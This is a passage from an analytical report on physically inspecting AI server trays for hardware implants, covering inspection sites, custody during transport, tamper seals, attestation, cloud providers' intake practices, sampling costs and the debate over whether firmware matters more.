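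At the rack factory, inspectors can examine a tray before workers close the lid and slide it into the cabinet, so they don't have to pull the tray out, open it or do an extra leak test. This cuts the lowest estimate for photographs and a flat X-ray from 21 minutes to 11. The reference cluster would then need three stations instead of five.

A hub would receive racks from the factory, inspect them and send them on. Unloading, inspection, reloading and the detour by truck would take two to four days and cost $16 million to $32 million in idle hardware. The company could keep its scanners and few specialists in one place and use them for one cluster after another. But a hub would be an attractive target, because an attacker who bribed its staff could reach every tray the company buys.

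At the data center, the buyer's own staff can inspect the trays just before first use, so the trays don't travel by truck after inspection. If the hall is still waiting for power, cooling or network connections, the inspection doesn't delay the build. But a builder can't count on such a wait, and construction work nearby could shake an inspection machine that has to show details of 20 micrometers.

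A company could also start the cluster immediately and rotate its trays out for inspection over the following year. Technicians would pull about 104 trays a day and replace them with spares that had already passed. Slow scans would then need 22 stations instead of 57. But an altered tray would run for six months on average before it was inspected, and the SL5 draft calls for inspection before first use. Rotation makes more sense for the periodic inspections that the draft also calls for, starting with trays that come out for repair anyway.

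### Custody on the road

A factory image shows a tray as it was on the day the image was taken, so the buyer then has to make sure that nobody opens the tray on its way to the data center. Recent thefts show how easily criminals can get hold of this kind of cargo. *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* (Brink, 2026) describes a truck with a food company's logo that picked up six pallets in Oakland on August 29. The truck made several stops that lasted hours, and investigators lost its trail in San Bernardino County. Police have confirmed that they are investigating a theft, but they have not confirmed the value of the cargo.

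Overhaul, which sells supply-chain security, has recorded more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment and a 34% rise in such thefts since 2024, according to *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026). An Overhaul executive says crime rings have accomplices among drivers and warehouse operators (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*).

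GPS trackers and security escorts don't always prevent theft in transit. Thieves fake GPS signals, according to *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* in Tom's Hardware, so a tracker could show a truck on the highway while it is parked in a warehouse. Thieves have also rammed escort vehicles, according to *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, also in Tom's Hardware.

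None of these reports mentions implants. Unlike a thief, a spy has to return the cargo on time and looking untouched, but both need a few hours alone with the truck. In a three-hour stop, a crew that worked as fast as the quickest inspectors could open about ten trays, or remove the cold plates from two.

The buyer therefore needs a seal on the tray itself that shows tampering. Ordinary stickers are a poor choice, because a hair dryer can loosen them. One cheap alternative is to paint glitter varnish over the lid screws at the factory and photograph it. The random pattern is very hard to copy, and software can compare the factory photograph with one taken on arrival. At two minutes a tray, checking the seals would take nine hours of work a day at the reference cluster.

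A switch under the lid is harder to defeat if it has its own power and keeps a protected record. HP builds such a switch into some of its laptops, which lock when someone removes the cover. Nvidia or its assemblers would have to build something similar into a server tray.

A second X-ray on arrival is most useful if the factory has already taken one of the same closed tray. A capacitor from a substitute supplier would appear in both images, so it wouldn't cause a false alarm, but a part added in transit would appear only in the second. This comparison can't reveal an implant already present when the factory took its image, so the factory image still has to match the design.

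### Platform certificates and attestation

A buyer can check some things without opening a tray. A platform certificate is a signed file that ties a device to its manufacturer, model and serial number and lists its internal components (NSA, *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide*, 2023). In a related check called attestation, a device reports cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware, signed with a key that stays inside a security chip.

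Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, tried out these methods at NIST on laptops and on ordinary servers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel. For the Dell server, the factory records the parts, signs the list and links it to a private key in the server. When the server arrives, software verifies the signature and checks that the server holds the key. It then compares the identities of the installed parts with the list, so a missing or swapped part shows up as a mismatch.

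Legitimate repairs also cause mismatches. If inspectors replace a suspicious module, the tray will keep failing the check until someone issues an updated certificate.

The team tested the Intel system by giving one computer another's parts list, and the check correctly failed. They also caught a simulated part swap on a virtual machine. But they caution that this was not a red-team exercise, in which someone tries to fool the system. They also left out anything a customer can't verify electronically.

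A passive implant probably falls into that gap. The software can list a processor or memory module because the part reports its identity when queried. A fake capacitor that only reads signals on a wire doesn't respond to queries, so the installed parts would still match the certificate. Even an implant that changes firmware might escape attestation if it supplied clean code when the security chip measured it and altered code when the controller ran it. A device can prevent this by running the same copy it measured.

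Electronic checks are still the best way to find altered firmware. They need the trays switched on, so in a hall without power, inspectors would have to wait or use a temporary supply.

### How cloud companies take in hardware

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* seems to be the most detailed published account. It covers the servers that handle AI requests from Apple's phones and computers, and describes how Apple takes high-resolution images of the components at the factory. These could be photographs, X-rays or both. Staff then seal each server and activate a tamper switch. When the servers reach the data center, several Apple teams cross-check data from independent sources while an outside observer watches. A server gets a certificate only after this check, and customers' devices will not send data to a server without one.

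Ernst & Young judged the controls effective for the year to April 2026 in its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026). Each server has to pass five checks, and Apple's software can run them on thousands of servers in one session. Checking records therefore looks feasible at the scale of the reference cluster, though this doesn't show how long the imaging takes. The auditors did not examine physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the servers.

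Apple also plans for the possibility that a few altered servers will get through inspection. It hides who sent each request, so an attacker can't steer a chosen person's data to a compromised server. This wouldn't help an AI company protect its model weights, because the attacker doesn't care which server leaks them. Apple designs its own chips and servers, which presumably gives it more say in the factory than a buyer of Nvidia racks has.

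Google and Microsoft have revealed less. At a NIST event in January 2026, their engineers argued that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone, according to a summary in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026). Neither company seems to have published how many servers it physically inspects, if any.

### A tiered scheme for the reference cluster

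The full slow scan needs 57 stations because every tray gets it. A cheaper plan is to give every tray the quick checks and save the slow scan for a random sample of 2%, or 756 trays in total. With the same 80% uptime as before, the workload is:

| Check | Trays a day | Minutes per tray | Stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate and firmware | 270 | Runs on the trays themselves | 0 |
| Photographs and flat X-ray | 270 | 30 | 8 |
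| Slow 3D scan | 5.4 | 240 | 2 |

Ten stations would need about 50 staff, plus the people who review the images. Adding two slow stations to the $12.8 million fast case brings the cost to about $15 million, or 0.15% of the price of the racks. A day of idle hardware would add $8 million. Every tray would still get an X-ray before first use, so the plan seems compatible with SR-10, the inspection control in the SL5 draft.

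The two slow stations can scan 9.6 trays a day, which leaves room for about four more trays with broken seals or unexplained parts. That may not be enough, because if reviewers couldn't settle 1% of the alarms, 13 suspicious parts would turn up each day and the buyer would need four slow stations.

The sample is good at finding widespread tampering. If an attacker has altered k trays and the slow scan always reveals the implant, the chance of catching at least one is

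1 − 0.98^k

The chance is 95% with 150 altered trays, about 50% with 35, and only 10% with five. Against a small, targeted attack, the buyer would therefore depend mostly on the fast image, which could miss a well-hidden part.

A buyer could make targeting harder by not telling suppliers which racks will go to its most sensitive site. An attacker who can't target those racks has to alter more boards, which raises the chance that someone's inspection sample includes one of them.

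### The objection that firmware matters more

Some hardware specialists doubt that looking for implants is worth the money. FitzPatrick, who trains security researchers in hardware attacks, responded to claims about implants in servers with *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, telling most companies that they don't need to look. Nobody had published a description of a real implant that inspectors could search for, so a thorough inspection would mean examining every part on the board, down to the capacitors. This would destroy the board and cost six or perhaps seven figures.

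FitzPatrick also asks why an attacker would bother with an implant when software and firmware offer many easier ways in. He argues that tearing down a few motherboards won't solve a company's problems if it hasn't asked its vendors how they protect their supply chains.

*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) supports the point about firmware. It reports an October 2026 warning from the security company Eclypsium that attackers could sabotage AI models through the firmware and software of the computers that run them. Eclypsium sells firmware checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but attackers can often change firmware remotely, while installing an implant requires physical access.

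Buyers can also question vendors more easily than before. In January 2026, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, published a list of security requirements for devices to go with an existing program of outside audits. The list includes signed firmware, protection against reverting to older versions and support for attestation, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. A buyer can put these requirements in a contract without opening any server trays.

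Thiergart and colleagues don't reply to FitzPatrick directly, but their draft contains an answer. They want AI companies not only to inspect the hardware but also to assess suppliers continuously and test that accelerators reject unsigned firmware. If a company closes off the easy routes through firmware, the state-backed adversary they consider has more reason to attempt a difficult one.

The two positions overlap. FitzPatrick accepts that implants are technically possible and says that an operator of critical infrastructure with a mature security program might benefit from a closer look. He also recommends setting security criteria for accepting the next generation of hardware, which is roughly what SR-10 does.

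His cost estimate rules out a thorough analysis of every tray. If the estimate is per board, analyzing the reference cluster's 50,400 main boards would cost at least $5 billion and destroy all of them. Analyzing only the ten main boards in the five compute trays set aside as reference units would cost $1 million to $10 million. That could be worthwhile, because the fast images are only as trustworthy as the reference they are compared against.

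FitzPatrick also seems right that a company should secure its firmware before it inspects hardware. But a buyer spending $9.8 billion on racks can afford both, and $15 million for inspection would hardly affect its firmware budget. Staffing is more likely to be a problem, since both programs need some of the same scarce hardware specialists.

### Trays that are easier to inspect

Cable-free trays help inspection because they look more uniform in photographs. Loose cables lie a little differently in every tray, so software that compares photographs would raise false alarms about them or have to ignore the areas they cross. It also helps that the new trays come apart into plug-in modules.

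An inspector might therefore pull out a main board with its cold plate still attached and X-ray it separately. A single module would probably fit into Omron's high-power VT-X850, so the buyer might not need a custom machine for whole trays. Taking the tray apart and reassembling it would add perhaps ten minutes if the coolant connections disconnect as easily as the electrical ones, which Nvidia doesn't seem to have specified.

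Thinner copper would save far more time. With half as much copper as in the slow estimate, the 3D scan would take about 37 minutes instead of 150, and the whole inspection about two hours instead of almost four. Scanning every tray in the reference cluster would then require about 28 stations instead of 57. Nvidia chooses the thickness to cool its chips, but it might be able to thin the plate over areas with no hot parts underneath.

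Published reference images would mainly save reviewers work. A manufacturer could release signed X-ray images of each board revision, along with a list of approved substitute parts. If this halved false alarms, the reference cluster would need seven reviewers instead of 13. The images would be useful only if buyers took their own in a comparable way. NIST recommends standard test methods so that different organizations can reproduce each other's measurements.

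Attackers could also study the published images, but a state can already buy a rack and X-ray it, so the buyer loses little by having the same images.
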